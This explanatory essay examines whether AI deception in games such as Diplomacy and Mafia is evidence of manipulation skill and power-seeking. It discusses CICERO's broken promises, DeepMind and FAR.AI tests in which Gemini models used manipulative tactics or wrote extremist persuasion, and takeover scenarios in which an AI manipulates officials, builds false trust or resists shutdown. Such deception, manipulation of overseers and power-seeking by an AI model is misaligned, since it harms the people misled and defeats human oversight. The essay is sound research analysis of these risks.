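# Deception of Individual Opponents in Games as Evidence of AI Manipulation Skill

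## What these tests measure and what they are used to argue

Researchers have built several kinds of test for whether an AI system can mislead or win over a particular opponent. Some use the board game Diplomacy or games in which players hide their roles or bargain. Others put the system in conversation with a person while it pursues a goal it does not disclose. People cite the results in a larger debate about whether AI systems could gain power by influencing people. The results need careful interpretation because a single score is often treated as evidence of winning a game, deceiving someone in it and changing what that person does, which are three separate achievements.

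### A betrayal in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a war game set in Europe just before the First World War. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) studies 249 online games between people and begins with an exchange between two long-standing allies. The player running Germany suggested that Austria send its armies east, offered to support them, and proposed that in the following year Austria deal with Turkey and Italy while Germany handled England and France. Austria called the plan perfect and was "Happy to follow through". Austria then invaded Germany, whose next message expressed surprise and regret.

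Germany's proposal was persuasion, meaning any influence, fair or unfair, aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Germany's means seem fair, since it laid out the plan and its benefits. Austria answered with a promise, which its orders then broke. The answer was also deceptive because it left Germany with a false belief about the coming turn that was useful to Austria.

It is harder to say whether Austria lied. Under the most common definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar must believe the statement is false. If Austria meant the promise and changed its mind an hour later, it broke its word without lying. The speed of the attack makes this unlikely, but the transcript cannot rule it out.

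The transcript also doesn't show whether Austria's answer changed what Germany did. Nobody recorded which orders Germany was planning before it read the message, so we can't compare them with its actual orders. Niculae and colleagues think the answer did change Germany's actions, on the plausible grounds that a forewarned Germany would have struck first.

### How the games work

Under the current rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), each of seven players controls one of the great powers of the period. The map contains 34 supply centres, and a power may keep one army or fleet for each centre it controls, so capturing centres lets it build the forces to capture more. A player who controls 18 centres wins, but the surviving players can also agree to share a draw. Only the allocation of countries is random.

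Each turn begins with negotiation, usually in private, which lasts half an hour on the first turn and 15 minutes on later ones. Players may say anything, and their agreements "do not bind a player". They then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time.

The rule on support forces players to talk to each other. All units have equal strength, so a lone attacker cannot dislodge a lone defender. A second unit has to support the attack instead of moving. That unit may belong to another player, but its order works only if it names the exact move that the attacker makes. A player therefore often needs a specific order from another player on a particular turn, and the written orders show afterwards whether that player gave it.

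Lying is one option among several in Diplomacy. The game's inventor, Allan Calhamer, wrote in *Introduction to Diplomacy* (1975) that players do better with alliances than without them, because some allies keep their word and because a player with no allies invites a pre-emptive attack. He advised betraying an ally only when the blow would be heavy enough to prevent retaliation.

The Diplomacy rulebook contains an example of a lie that is believed but gains the liar nothing. Russia has an army in Prussia and tells Germany that it will leave. Germany orders an army from Berlin into Prussia and a fleet from Kiel into Berlin. Russia orders its army to stay, so none of the pieces move. Germany has wasted two orders, but Russia has gained no territory and would have held Prussia against that lone army without lying.

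Social deduction games require some players to hide information from the others. In Mafia, also known as Werewolf, each player secretly receives a role. A small group of mafiosi know who their partners are, while the more numerous villagers know only their own roles. At night the mafiosi choose someone to kill, and by day the survivors argue about who is guilty and vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win if they remove every mafioso, and the mafiosi usually win if they equal the villagers in number. Other games in the genre have different roles and voting rules, but some players still hide something that the others try to work out.

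In Mafia, a mafioso who answers every question honestly loses, so a mafioso's lies show that the player understood the role. A Diplomacy player can go many turns without deceiving anyone, so a betrayal is better evidence of what the player chooses to do. It is also easier to identify whom the tested system is trying to influence in Diplomacy, because it talks privately with a particular person or AI system. Most talk in Mafia is addressed to the whole table, and a mafioso can survive because the villagers suspect each other, without having convinced any one of them.

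### Two working definitions

*AI Deception* (Park et al., 2023) defines deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in others in pursuit of some end other than the truth. This is the most common definition in work on AI. "Systematic" excludes accidents, such as a chatbot getting a date wrong. The other end might be winning a game or pleasing a user. Under this definition, an AI system deceives if its behaviour forms a pattern that people would call deceptive in a human, and if the pattern arose because the system was optimising for something besides accuracy. The definition does not require the system to have beliefs or desires of its own.

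Deception in this sense does not require words. Park and colleagues count a bluff by the poker program Pluribus as deception. Pluribus bet heavily without the best hand until its opponents folded. Deception and breaking a promise also do not always coincide. Park and colleagues divide an honest commitment into sincerity when the speaker makes it and faithfulness afterwards, and a player can fail at either. One drawback of defining deception by patterns is that even a damning transcript cannot quite satisfy the definition on its own. An investigator needs many games, or some record of what the system was planning when it sent the message.

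*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), has the most useful definition of manipulation for testing. It defines manipulation as persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the target's ability to reason. Rational persuasion offers evidence that the target can examine and reject, while coercion removes options and leaves the target's reasoning alone. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and they look for eight tactics in a model's messages, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, invented urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception.

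Several of those tactics don't require a false statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* gives the example of Irving, who wants his friend Tonya to choose one option over another. He can nag her, threaten to sulk, or dwell on whatever she already fears about the alternative. A test that only counts lies would miss all three tactics.

Austria's promise raises the reverse problem. Germany may have reasoned well from a false premise, and it is not obvious that anything weakened its ability to reason. Akbulut and colleagues count misrepresentation as a way of bypassing informed reasoning. That is sensible for an experiment, but philosophers have not agreed on a general account of manipulation. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a philosophical paper, argues that the most influential account fails. That account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery that leads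 people to violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion. Because there is no agreed account, two teams can report different amounts of manipulation in the same conversation, which makes their tests hard to compare.

### Capability, propensity and efficacy

A system's capability is what it can do when asked to or when it tries. Its propensity is how often it does so in given conditions, including when nobody asked. Efficacy is how much an attempt at influence changes the counterpart's beliefs or behaviour.

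The DeepMind study tested capability, propensity and efficacy. Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, an outcome to pursue without disclosing it to the person in the conversation. When the instructions also told the model to use manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its responses in discussions of public policy contained at least one, which is evidence of capability. When the instructions gave the goal but didn't ask for manipulative tactics, and told the model not to invent misinformation or deceive, the figure was 8.8%. This second figure measures propensity under those instructions, and different wording could easily change it. To measure efficacy, the researchers compared people who had talked to the model with people who had read information cards and checked, for instance, how many in each group would sign a petition that matched the hidden goal.

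Diplomacy allows another way of measuring efficacy, because players can state their plans before anyone talks to them. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, asked human players to enter their intended orders before each round of negotiation. Suppose Germany plans to send a fleet to the North Sea, England suggests Sweden instead, and Germany's final order is Sweden. England has persuaded Germany. Write a for the suggested action, I for the counterpart's initial orders and F for its final ones:

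persuasion: a ∈ F and a ∉ I

A player breaks a commitment if they commit to an action that is not among their orders, so identifying a broken commitment requires only that player's own orders.

Neither formula includes winning or motives, so honest advice that helps both sides counts as persuasion. Suppose a player agrees with England to move to Sweden, then moves to Denmark because France looks threatening, and forgets to tell England. The player has broken a commitment without intending to deceive. Wongkamjan and colleagues still classify this as deception because England is left with a false belief. It probably isn't deception under the stricter definition, which requires the false belief to serve some purpose.

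Comparing a player's orders before and after a conversation shows whether that player changed plans, but leaves the cause uncertain. Germany might have settled on Sweden after another ten minutes with the map, or because France proposed it too. A randomised comparison with a control group can establish the cause for the group as a whole, since people who only read cards also have time to think, but it cannot show which participants would have signed the petition anyway.

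### What a proxy has to do

Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep resources, authority or control that would help with many different goals. Researchers cannot run a straightforward experiment on it with real stakes because they may not inflict real harm on participants. Akbulut and colleagues give much the same reason for using invented funds and food supplements in their trials. Researchers therefore use a proxy, something measurable that serves as evidence about something they cannot measure directly.

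A proxy has to measure what it is named for. Wongkamjan and colleagues detected broken commitments automatically, using software that translates chat messages into game moves. When they checked this method against a sample of about 4,800 messages, its precision was 0.51, meaning that about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real. The persuasion detector had a higher precision of 0.81.

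Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative tactics in a model's messages did not consistently predict its success in influencing people. Even an accurate count of tactics before release may therefore be a poor substitute for expensive trials. They also object to benchmarks confined to game-like settings because these miss the open-ended situations where harm would occur. A good score may also reflect something other than manipulation skill, since a Diplomacy player with ordinary skill at talking may win through sharp tactical play or a strong starting country.

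It is especially hard to check whether test scores track power-seeking, because there is no agreed record of how much power each system has sought outside the tests. Much of the case for using Diplomacy as a proxy therefore rests on the resemblance between supply centres and power. Supply centres are useful for almost any plan, and holding more of them makes it easier to take others. But the rules tell every player to collect them, so a system that does so is following instructions. This gives some evidence of its capability, but little of what it would pursue unprompted.

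Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from games played by CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy system. Park and colleagues cited it as a leading example of learned deception and warned that AI systems may come to use such tactics to increase their power. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran their own games with CICERO and wrote that the abilities they examined do not significantly endanger society.

The main alternative to these tests is an experiment that measures population-level attitude shift, which is the average change in stated opinion across many people after contact with an AI, compared with a control group. Such experiments offer large samples and real political opinions, in a setting where no game rules permit lying. But the result is an average, so a shift of five points on a hundred-point scale could mean that everyone moved by five points, or that one person in ten moved by fifty and the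 rest did not move. Assessing targeted manipulation, in which an AI moves a chosen person towards a specific belief or act that serves a hidden goal, requires knowing which person moved and what that person did next.

The dispute is over whether success against one chosen person is better evidence about power-seeking than an average shift in many people's attitudes. The answer may differ for capability and propensity, since a test can show that a system is able to win over a key person without showing that it would try.

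## Arguments that influence over chosen individuals matters more for gaining power

The case for treating success against one chosen person as the better evidence starts from how institutions make decisions. In steps, it runs:

1. In many institutions a few people hold the authority to make the most important decisions.
2. To gain power, an AI system needs specific acts from those people, such as granting access or approving a purchase. It gains little if they merely come to think better of AI.
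3. Those people have reasons to refuse, because the acts go against their interests or their duties.
4. Therefore the persuasion skill that matters most for gaining power is the ability to move a particular, wary person to a particular act.

### Concentrated authority

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI system that had escaped human control would still need humans for its energy and hardware until robots are as common and dexterous as people. They also argue that in a government or company with a strong hierarchy, it is enough to influence the leaders, because the leaders can influence everyone below them. Their example is a dictator who helps the AI in exchange for technological or political advantages.

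A dictatorship is the easiest case for the first premise, which weakens as decisions need more signatures. Suppose an act requires the approval of k people, and a system can win over each of them with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

probability of obtaining the act = pᵏ

If an AI system has an 80% chance of persuading any one person, it succeeds four times in five when one person decides, but only about one time in three when five people must all agree. Real committees probably protect less than this calculation suggests, because their members are not independent. Five officials who read briefings from the same AI system could all make the same mistake.

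Some direct evidence now supports the second premise, that getting people to act is different from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions. They measured how far people came to support a petition and whether they signed it with their name and email address. The models and prompts that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the researchers found no correlation between the two effects. They compared only 15 experimental conditions in one study and eight in the other, so they could have missed a weak correlation. Even so, experimenters clearly can't rely on people's stated opinions to predict what they will do.

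Anna Gausen argues in her talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* that many other AI risks, including loss of control, at some point require a system to get a human to do something. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, also treat the choices of individual decision-makers as what is at risk, although the eight researchers they surveyed disagreed about how effective such persuasion would be.

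On the third premise, Bengio and colleagues note that some people are harder to persuade than others, and that each attempt risks leaking part of the plan. An official who refuses a strange request may report it, whereas an advertisement that leaves 99 people in 100 unmoved has only wasted some money. A high success rate with easy targets is therefore poor evidence of how a system would fare against a hard one. Bengio and colleagues suggest that an AI could get around these difficulties by building up trust before it starts to manipulate, or by nudging someone who is already hesitating between two options. It might also accept the risk of exposure if it expected its operators to shut it down anyway.

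An earlier version of the idea is less specific about whom an AI would need to influence. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the sixth chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. One is social manipulation, which would help it escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it favours. Escaping control could depend on influencing one person with the right password, but winning support seems more likely to involve influencing many people. Bostrom also counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, and no victory over a single opponent could establish that.

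The same summary quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. He points out that brains grew far more in the long period before humans appeared than they did with humans, yet the earlier growth brought no such gain in power. The same doubt applies to persuasion, since a system might be more persuasive than any human and still be constrained by a budget limit or a court.

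### Elections, markets and small shifts

Bengio and colleagues write that a rogue AI could gain influence by manipulating public opinion as well as individuals, and they expect persuasion on social media to affect elections. An AI could use that influence to obtain, for example, more data centres or weaker regulation of AI.

Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, gives the most exact account of how mass opinion turns into power. In his model, a ruling elite can carry out a policy only with majority support. If p is the share of the public that favours the policy, the elite can enact it when

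p ≥ ½

and the cost of changing p rises faster than the size of the change. A shift of one percentage point is decisive if support stands at 49.5%, and worthless if it stands at 40%. Kunievsky shows that an elite which may later want the opposite policy should either leave opinion alone or push it towards an even split, where the next reversal will be cheap. Cheaper persuasion speeds up this drift. A second elite that alternates in power with the first complicates matters, because each then has a reason to move opinion far enough from the middle that its rival cannot easily undo the change.

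Kunievsky's model shows that influencing leaders may not be enough. A leader who needs a majority cannot deliver an unpopular policy, even if an AI has completely won that leader over. But the elite in the model already governs. The model explains how people in office could use mass persuasion to get their way, and is weaker evidence about how an outsider, human or AI, would gain power. Kunievsky also assumes that changing the minds of a small group is much easier than changing those of a whole society, which helps the case for influencing individuals.

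Small effects add up when enough people are involved. If ten million people discuss an election with an AI and one in a thousand switches from one candidate to the other as a result, the margin moves by 20,000 votes, since each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. Nearly all of those conversations would count as failures in an experiment that tested whether the AI could persuade one particular person.

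Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, argue that contests of persuasion settle many of society's decisions, including choices about legislation and investment. AI beat skilled human persuaders in their experiments, which they say could concentrate power in two ways. Campaigns, companies or states with the best systems could defeat rivals who have a stronger case. If everyone has the same access, power could instead pass to the companies that build the systems, because those companies decide which positions their models will argue for. A test that measures only whether an AI can deceive one official would miss both risks.

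They also describe several limits on mass persuasion that affect the persuasion of chosen individuals differently. Most of the change in attitudes had faded when they contacted participants again months later. That matters to a political movement, but an official only has to stay persuaded long enough to sign. Platforms can also limit reach by checking who is allowed to send messages. A mass campaign can do without any particular person, but a system that needs one official has to reach that official. Finally, the number of people who see a message tends to vary far more than the message's persuasiveness, so for mass influence, control of a popular platform may be worth more than skill in conversation.

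An AI could also combine the two routes by influencing the constituents who write to a politician. A small shift among many constituents could then put pressure on that politician.

### Power through usefulness and trust

An AI system might not need to overcome any resistance. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) describes a hypothetical busy politician whose AI falsely reports that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. The AI has been right many times, and when the politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Staff and a think tank seem to confirm the accusation, but their information also comes from AI.

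In the post's story, the politician has good reason to trust the AI, so the outcome depends on whether they notice that one claim among many is false. The post says it is therefore wrong to picture AI persuasion as a salesman working on a reluctant customer. It adds, more tentatively, that such persuasion may seldom need explicit lies, because a system can highlight some evidence and ignore the rest. The argument relies on the strong assumptions that the AI is trying hard to mislead, that other AI systems may collude with it, and that nobody has put safeguards in place. The story is good evidence that such a case is conceivable, but poor evidence of how often one would occur.

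It does expose an ambiguity in the third premise. The politician has a reason to resist, since dismissing a loyal adviser would do harm, but trusts the AI and so is not on guard. If most powerful people come to trust their AI systems this way, a test against suspicious strangers measures a skill that an AI working for them would rarely need.

Power could also shift without deception. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that humans could lose control of their civilisation through small improvements in AI, "without any coordinated power-seeking". According to the paper, economies, states and cultures have served human interests because they needed human participation, so people would lose influence as AI replaced them. Companies that replaced people with AI would also gain money they could use to shape policy and public opinion in favour of further replacement.

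The change might be hard to see. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. A minister might still sign every decision while an AI system drafted all the options. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, describes an intermediate stage in which teams of humans and AI outcompete humans working alone. If the output of those teams reflects human values poorly, important work could drift away from what people want, even while people still take part in it.

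*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that in such scenarios, AI systems take over decisions without people ever challenging them. This is a serious weakness, because people who lose work or influence have every reason to complain. *Gradual Disempowerment* partly answers the objection by arguing that the same process weakens the mechanisms that now give people influence. Whether complaints would come too late is an open question about institutions that experiments on persuasion won't settle.

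Gradual loss of influence is also not power-seeking in the strict sense, since it can happen without any system acting to gain power. It is a reason to worry about more than deception, but the argument about chosen individuals still holds in a narrower set of cases. That argument is convincing when few people make the decision, when the system needs them to act soon, and when doing so would harm them or those they serve. Over several years in a democracy, influence over large numbers of people could matter just as much.

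### Skill and motive

A system can be skilled enough to talk a wary person into a harmful act without being disposed to use that skill to gain power. Power-seeking requires the disposition as well as the skill.

Before discussing persuasion, Bengio and colleagues suppose that a superintelligent agent with a misaligned goal of preserving itself already exists, and then ask which skills would make it dangerous. They argue separately that self-preservation and power are useful for almost any goal, so an agent is likely to develop these aims whatever goal it starts with. A reader can agree that persuasion would be dangerous in the hands of such an agent but still doubt that training will produce one, and better scores at deception would not resolve that doubt.

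A model's willingness to follow a harmful instruction is distinct from both its skill and its motives. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from FAR.AI, measures whether models will attempt harmful persuasion, regardless of whether it works. When a prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro to persuade someone to join ISIS, it produced empathetic and coercive arguments for doing so. The model's safeguards failed, but the motive came from the prompt. A skilled system with no motive of its own can still be dangerous, because a person can supply one. A test in which researchers order a system to deceive is therefore reasonable evidence about misuse, but much weaker evidence that the system would seek power for itself.

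Deception without instructions to deceive is better evidence of power-seeking than deception on request, but it is still incomplete. Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal even when they did not ask for manipulative tactics, so when it used such tactics anyway, it was choosing only how to pursue the goal they had set. To seek power, it would have to adopt gaining influence as a goal, at least as a step towards something else. The results still have some value, because a system that readily deceives people for an assigned goal would probably do so for a goal of its own, if it had one.

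A system might also try to gain influence over its operators and do it badly, which would reveal the motive without the skill. A test that records only successes would miss that evidence.

### Five criteria for judging a test

The arguments above give reason to look for five things in a test: a specific target, an undisclosed goal, a reason for the target to resist, an outcome in which the target gives up something of value, and deception that the system was not told to use. The last is evidence about the system's propensity to deceive, and the others are mainly evidence about its capability.

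**A specific target.** The test should fix in advance whom the system has to influence. Otherwise the system may succeed by finding people who are easy to persuade, which doesn't show that it could persuade the person whose decision it needs. Suppose it can win over one stranger in 20. If it may approach 100 people, it has a better than 99% chance of persuading at least one, but its chance with the one person who controls a budget is still 5%, or less if that person is unusually careful. A specific target matters less where many people hold the same authority and any of them would do.

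The counterpart in a test should not know what the system is trying to achieve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, so secrecy about the goal is close to the centre of the concept. If the counterpart knows the goal, the test does not show that the system could influence someone who would object to it. Such a test may still reveal a way of gaining power, because a dictator who trades favours with an AI could know its goal.

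The counterpart in a test should have a reason to resist, either because complying means giving up something they care about or because it conflicts with a task they have accepted. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause. A test that uses only willing people can't show that the system could overcome opposition. People can have a reason to resist without being suspicious, as the politician with the trusted AI shows, so a good test would also record whether the counterpart was on guard and, ideally, compare people who were with people who were not.

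The test should measure whether the counterpart does something that requires a real sacrifice. People who report a new opinion may not act on it, and those who take a small action may not take one that puts more at risk. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the acts they measured required relatively little of participants. Even in the later fundraising experiment against professional canvassers, people were giving away part of a £1 bonus. Games can impose heavier losses, but only of points or territory, which players may risk far more readily than their jobs.

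To test whether a system deceives without being told to, the instructions should leave honest ways of succeeding open, and should neither request deception nor make it the obvious way to comply. A test that requires lying does not show that the system would lie when it had a choice. The rules of a game can also require deception, as they do for a mafioso in Mafia. Researchers should also check whether the deception made any difference. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of success "persuasive efficacy" because it counts every change of belief or behaviour, whether fair arguments or manipulative ones produced it. A system could therefore deceive someone without instruction and succeed entirely because of the honest part of what it said.

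## CICERO's Diplomacy games against people

The best-known evidence that an AI can deceive a particular opponent comes from CICERO, which Meta built to play Diplomacy. It was the first AI to reach human level in the full game, including the negotiations. Earlier programs had beaten people at chess, Go and poker, where talking to an opponent gains nothing, or had played Diplomacy without messages. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how CICERO works and how it fared against people.

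CICERO's language model has 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, so its results are poor evidence of how persuasive current models are. They are still useful because Meta released the system, which let other researchers run it again and separately measure how often it won, broke promises and changed what people did.

### From a plan to a message

CICERO combined a strategic program, which chose its orders, with a language model, which wrote its messages. A list of planned orders linked the two. Bakhtin and colleagues call this list an intent, and it covers both CICERO and the player it is talking to. On each turn CICERO:

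1. predicted what the other players would do;
2. chose its own orders in response;
3. wrote messages to fit those orders;
4. discarded messages that looked wrong or likely to hurt its prospects.

The predictions started from an imitation model, which had learned from human games what people tend to order after a given conversation. On its own, this model was easily misled by false messages. In the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) describe a position in which the model gave England a 94% chance of sending an army to Norway. When they added a message in which Russia thanked England for agreeing to go to Belgium instead, the model put 85% on Belgium, even though England had made no such agreement. In human games such thanks usually follow a real agreement, and the model had learned to predict the move from the thanks, whether or not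 there was an agreement behind it.

CICERO corrected for this by assuming that players also want to do well. It predicted that each player would choose the policy π, meaning a probability for every possible set of orders, that maximises

U(π) = u(π) − λ D(π‖τ)

Here u is the player's expected final score, τ is the imitation model's forecast, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. A large λ keeps the prediction close to what people usually do after such a conversation, while a small λ makes the predicted player choose whatever gives the highest expected score, regardless of what anyone has said. Because each player's λ was unknown, CICERO allowed for values from 0.001 to 0.3.

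Bakhtin and colleagues describe three versions of a game in which CICERO, playing France, proposed ending a damaging fight with England. In the first, England agreed and asked France to pull back its fleet. CICERO predicted an 85% probability that England would retreat, and it withdrew the fleet. In the second, England replied that it could not trust France, so CICERO predicted an attack and attacked with the fleet. In the third, England demanded that France also move two armies away. CICERO withdrew the fleet but left the armies in place, because moving them would have left France vulnerable.

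To choose its own orders, CICERO gave each candidate set a the value

V(a) = u(a) + λ log τ(a)

where u(a) is CICERO's expected final score and τ(a) is the chance that a person in its position would give those orders after the same conversations. The second term favours orders that fit what CICERO has said. But λ was only 0.003 here, which made promises cheap to break. Suppose CICERO has offered to help England, and the imitation model therefore gives 60% to orders that help England and 5% to orders that attack it. The natural logarithm of 60/5 is about 2.5, so helping earns a bonus of about 0.0075. CICERO will attack anyway if doing so raises its expected score by more than 0.75 percentage points, in a game where the average player scores 14.3%.

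CICERO also chose which orders to request from the other player, picking the set that was best for CICERO from those the player seemed reasonably likely to give. The language model then wrote a message to match both these orders and CICERO's own planned orders. CICERO was therefore designed to be truthful about its own plans, while its advice to others served its own interests.

Training the language model to do this required care because people lie in Diplomacy. If a player promises support and then attacks, a model trained on the message and the actual orders will learn to promise support when it plans to attack. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore labelled each message with the orders that would probably have followed if the conversation had ended there in agreement. The software that made these labels learned from games without the 5% of turns most likely to contain lies. Brown and colleagues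 identified those turns by estimating how likely the other player was to complain of a lie on the next turn. Two expert players on the team then judged messages from 126 positions without knowing which version of the model had written them. They rated 93% of CICERO's messages as consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version that did not use intents.

Several filters then removed bad messages, and one set of them screened out nonsense. Another filter dropped messages that made CICERO's planned orders seem less likely, and in a test it caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan. A third filter predicted how the counterpart would react to each of eight candidate messages and estimated CICERO's expected score in each case. If the scores differed enough to matter, which happened about 15% of the time, CICERO discarded the worst three messages and chose at random among the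 rest.

This last filter mainly stopped CICERO from telling victims about an attack. It gave CICERO only a little strategic control over what it said, because CICERO avoided the most damaging messages but never searched for the most persuasive one.

### How an honest message could become a broken promise

CICERO recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest version. A message could therefore match the plan when CICERO sent it but be false two minutes later. For example, CICERO might plan to support England and say so, then receive a better offer from Germany and decide to attack England instead. The design didn't require it to tell England about the change. The value filter probably made CICERO less likely to send a correction, since warning a victim usually lowers the attacker's expected score.

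The promise could even help cause the betrayal. CICERO predicted England's orders from their conversation, so a promise of support could lead it to predict that England would leave the border undefended, which would make an attack more profitable. At the next recalculation, CICERO might therefore attack because England had believed the promise, even though no step involved choosing to say something false.

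Fast games added another source of inconsistency. To keep up, the team ran each conversation on its own computer. The computers worked independently, and an incoming message interrupted only the one handling that conversation. The computer generating messages to England could therefore be using slightly older information than the one generating messages to Germany.

CICERO's promises about later turns were backed by even less planning, because it planned strategically only for the current turn. For later turns, the imitation model filled in orders that a human player might have in mind. If CICERO offered to keep a border empty next year, the offer reflected what people tend to say and do in such positions. CICERO had not calculated whether keeping the promise would be in its interest.

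Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO did not model how its messages might affect its relationships with other players over the course of a game. The part of the system that estimated its expected score used the board and recent orders as input, but none of the conversation. It could learn that players tend to retaliate when attacked, but not that they hold grudges when lied to. CICERO could predict hostility from an angry message once it had received one, but it did not take that anger into account when deciding whether to keep its word.

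This is a strange way to play Diplomacy, where a reputation for keeping promises is valuable. It also limits what CICERO's betrayals can show about long-term manipulation, because a con artist builds trust to exploit it later, and CICERO could not plan that far ahead.

### The league result

CICERO played 40 games against 82 people in an online league between August and October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. Users were told that the website took part in AI research, but these players were not told that one of their opponents was an AI. Brown and colleagues wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as human, and they also feared that people would treat a known bot differently. In earlier experiments without messages, some players had tried to identify the bot so they could attack it.

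The games stopped after eight game years unless someone had already won outright. Each player then received a share of the points according to the square of the number of supply centres they held:

score of player i = cᵢ² / (c₁² + c₂² + … + c₇²)

CICERO's mean score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents. The second figure follows from the first because the scores in each game add up to 100% and CICERO had six opponents. CICERO finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. Only one player said they suspected it was a bot, and they did so after a game had ended.

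These scores measure the whole system, so they can't separate good negotiation from good tactics. Brown and colleagues came closer to separating the two by comparing the orders CICERO had planned at the start of each turn with the orders it would give after talking. They counted coordinated support moves, in which one player supports a move that another player then makes. Talking raised these from about 2.1 to 2.6 per game. The human players in the same games averaged 3.5.

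CICERO therefore gained something from conversation but coordinated less well than people did. Because the comparison changes only CICERO's orders and keeps everyone else's fixed, it shows that CICERO adapted its plans to what others told it, but not whether CICERO changed other players' plans.

Bakhtin and colleagues give an example of CICERO changing someone's mind in a test game against a member of their team. CICERO played France, and Turkey demanded Tunis. CICERO refused and suggested that Turkey take Serbia and Rome instead. When Turkey objected that these targets were impossible, CICERO named the fleet moves that would reach them, and Turkey agreed. This was fair persuasion, since Turkey could check the moves on the board. A count of changed minds would include this case along with any in which CICERO succeeded by lying.

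### Did CICERO lie?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made CICERO "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Vice's *Meta's board gaming AI learned not to lie* gave practical reasons for this, explaining that honesty is more common and more useful among strong players because dependable alliances make more complex strategies possible. Answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, the team said that CICERO might change its mind about its moves but "does not intentionally lie". According to *AI Deception*, Meta also claimed that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab" its allies.

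Park and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception* after reading the game transcripts. In their main example, CICERO played France. It planned with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception and argue that a change of mind cannot explain it, because CICERO had already planned the attack when it reassured England.

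The order of events suggests that CICERO meant to deceive England, but doesn't prove it, because CICERO recalculates its plan after every message. The forum essay *We need to talk about Cicero* goes through the exchange message by message. In its first message to Germany, CICERO asked which of them should advance into the North Sea, so it may not yet have settled on an attack. It could have planned to support England when it wrote to England, and decided to attack afterwards. Even its remark to Germany that England expected its support could have been an accurate report of what England believed because of a plan CICERO had since abandoned.

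The essay rejects this defence of CICERO as an absurd account of deception. It argues that what matters is whether the messages and moves together look strategically deceptive and leave another player worse off. It compares CICERO to someone who agrees to share a flat, then gets a dream job in another town and doesn't tell their future flatmate for weeks. Even though they meant the original promise, their silence is worse than changing their mind and saying so straight away.

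CICERO's design supports part of each account. In Meta's favour, CICERO had no step at which it chose a false plan to announce, and honest messages followed by recalculation could have produced the whole exchange. But CICERO also took account of what each player knew. When it coordinated an attack with an ally, it predicted the victim's orders assuming the victim had not heard about the attack. England's false belief therefore helped make the attack look attractive, whether or not CICERO had set out to create that belief.

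Knowing what CICERO planned when it wrote to England would settle most of this. If it planned to support England, it changed course afterwards. If it planned to attack, the language model produced a message that contradicted the plan and the filters failed to catch it, which would be much closer to what Park and colleagues describe. We can't tell which happened from a transcript of the messages.

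The other examples in *AI Deception* vary in strength. In another exchange, CICERO, playing France, agreed with England to keep troops out of an area and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. This is a clear betrayal, and recalculation easily explains it. Playing Austria, CICERO broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and, when asked why, replied that it had expected Russia to betray it first. The reply is weak evidence of its real reason, because Brown and colleagues found that the language model was poor at explaining the reasoning behind a set of orders.

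Once, after CICERO's servers had been down for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and CICERO said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this false answer may have made the player more trusting. But CICERO's strategic plans contained only game orders, so the answer almost certainly came from its language model imitating human chat. CICERO's developers had blocked about 100 words and phrases to prevent such inventions.

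A few striking transcripts are not enough to show the systematic pattern that Park and colleagues' own definition requires. They also expect an honest speaker to keep the commitment, and the essay points out that this standard would count someone as dishonest for withdrawing openly and in good time. They call CICERO an "expert liar", which is stronger than their evidence supports. Meta's assurances were misleading in a different way, because they concerned what CICERO planned when it wrote a message, while the other players needed to know what it would do at the end of the turn.

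### Measuring persuasion move by move

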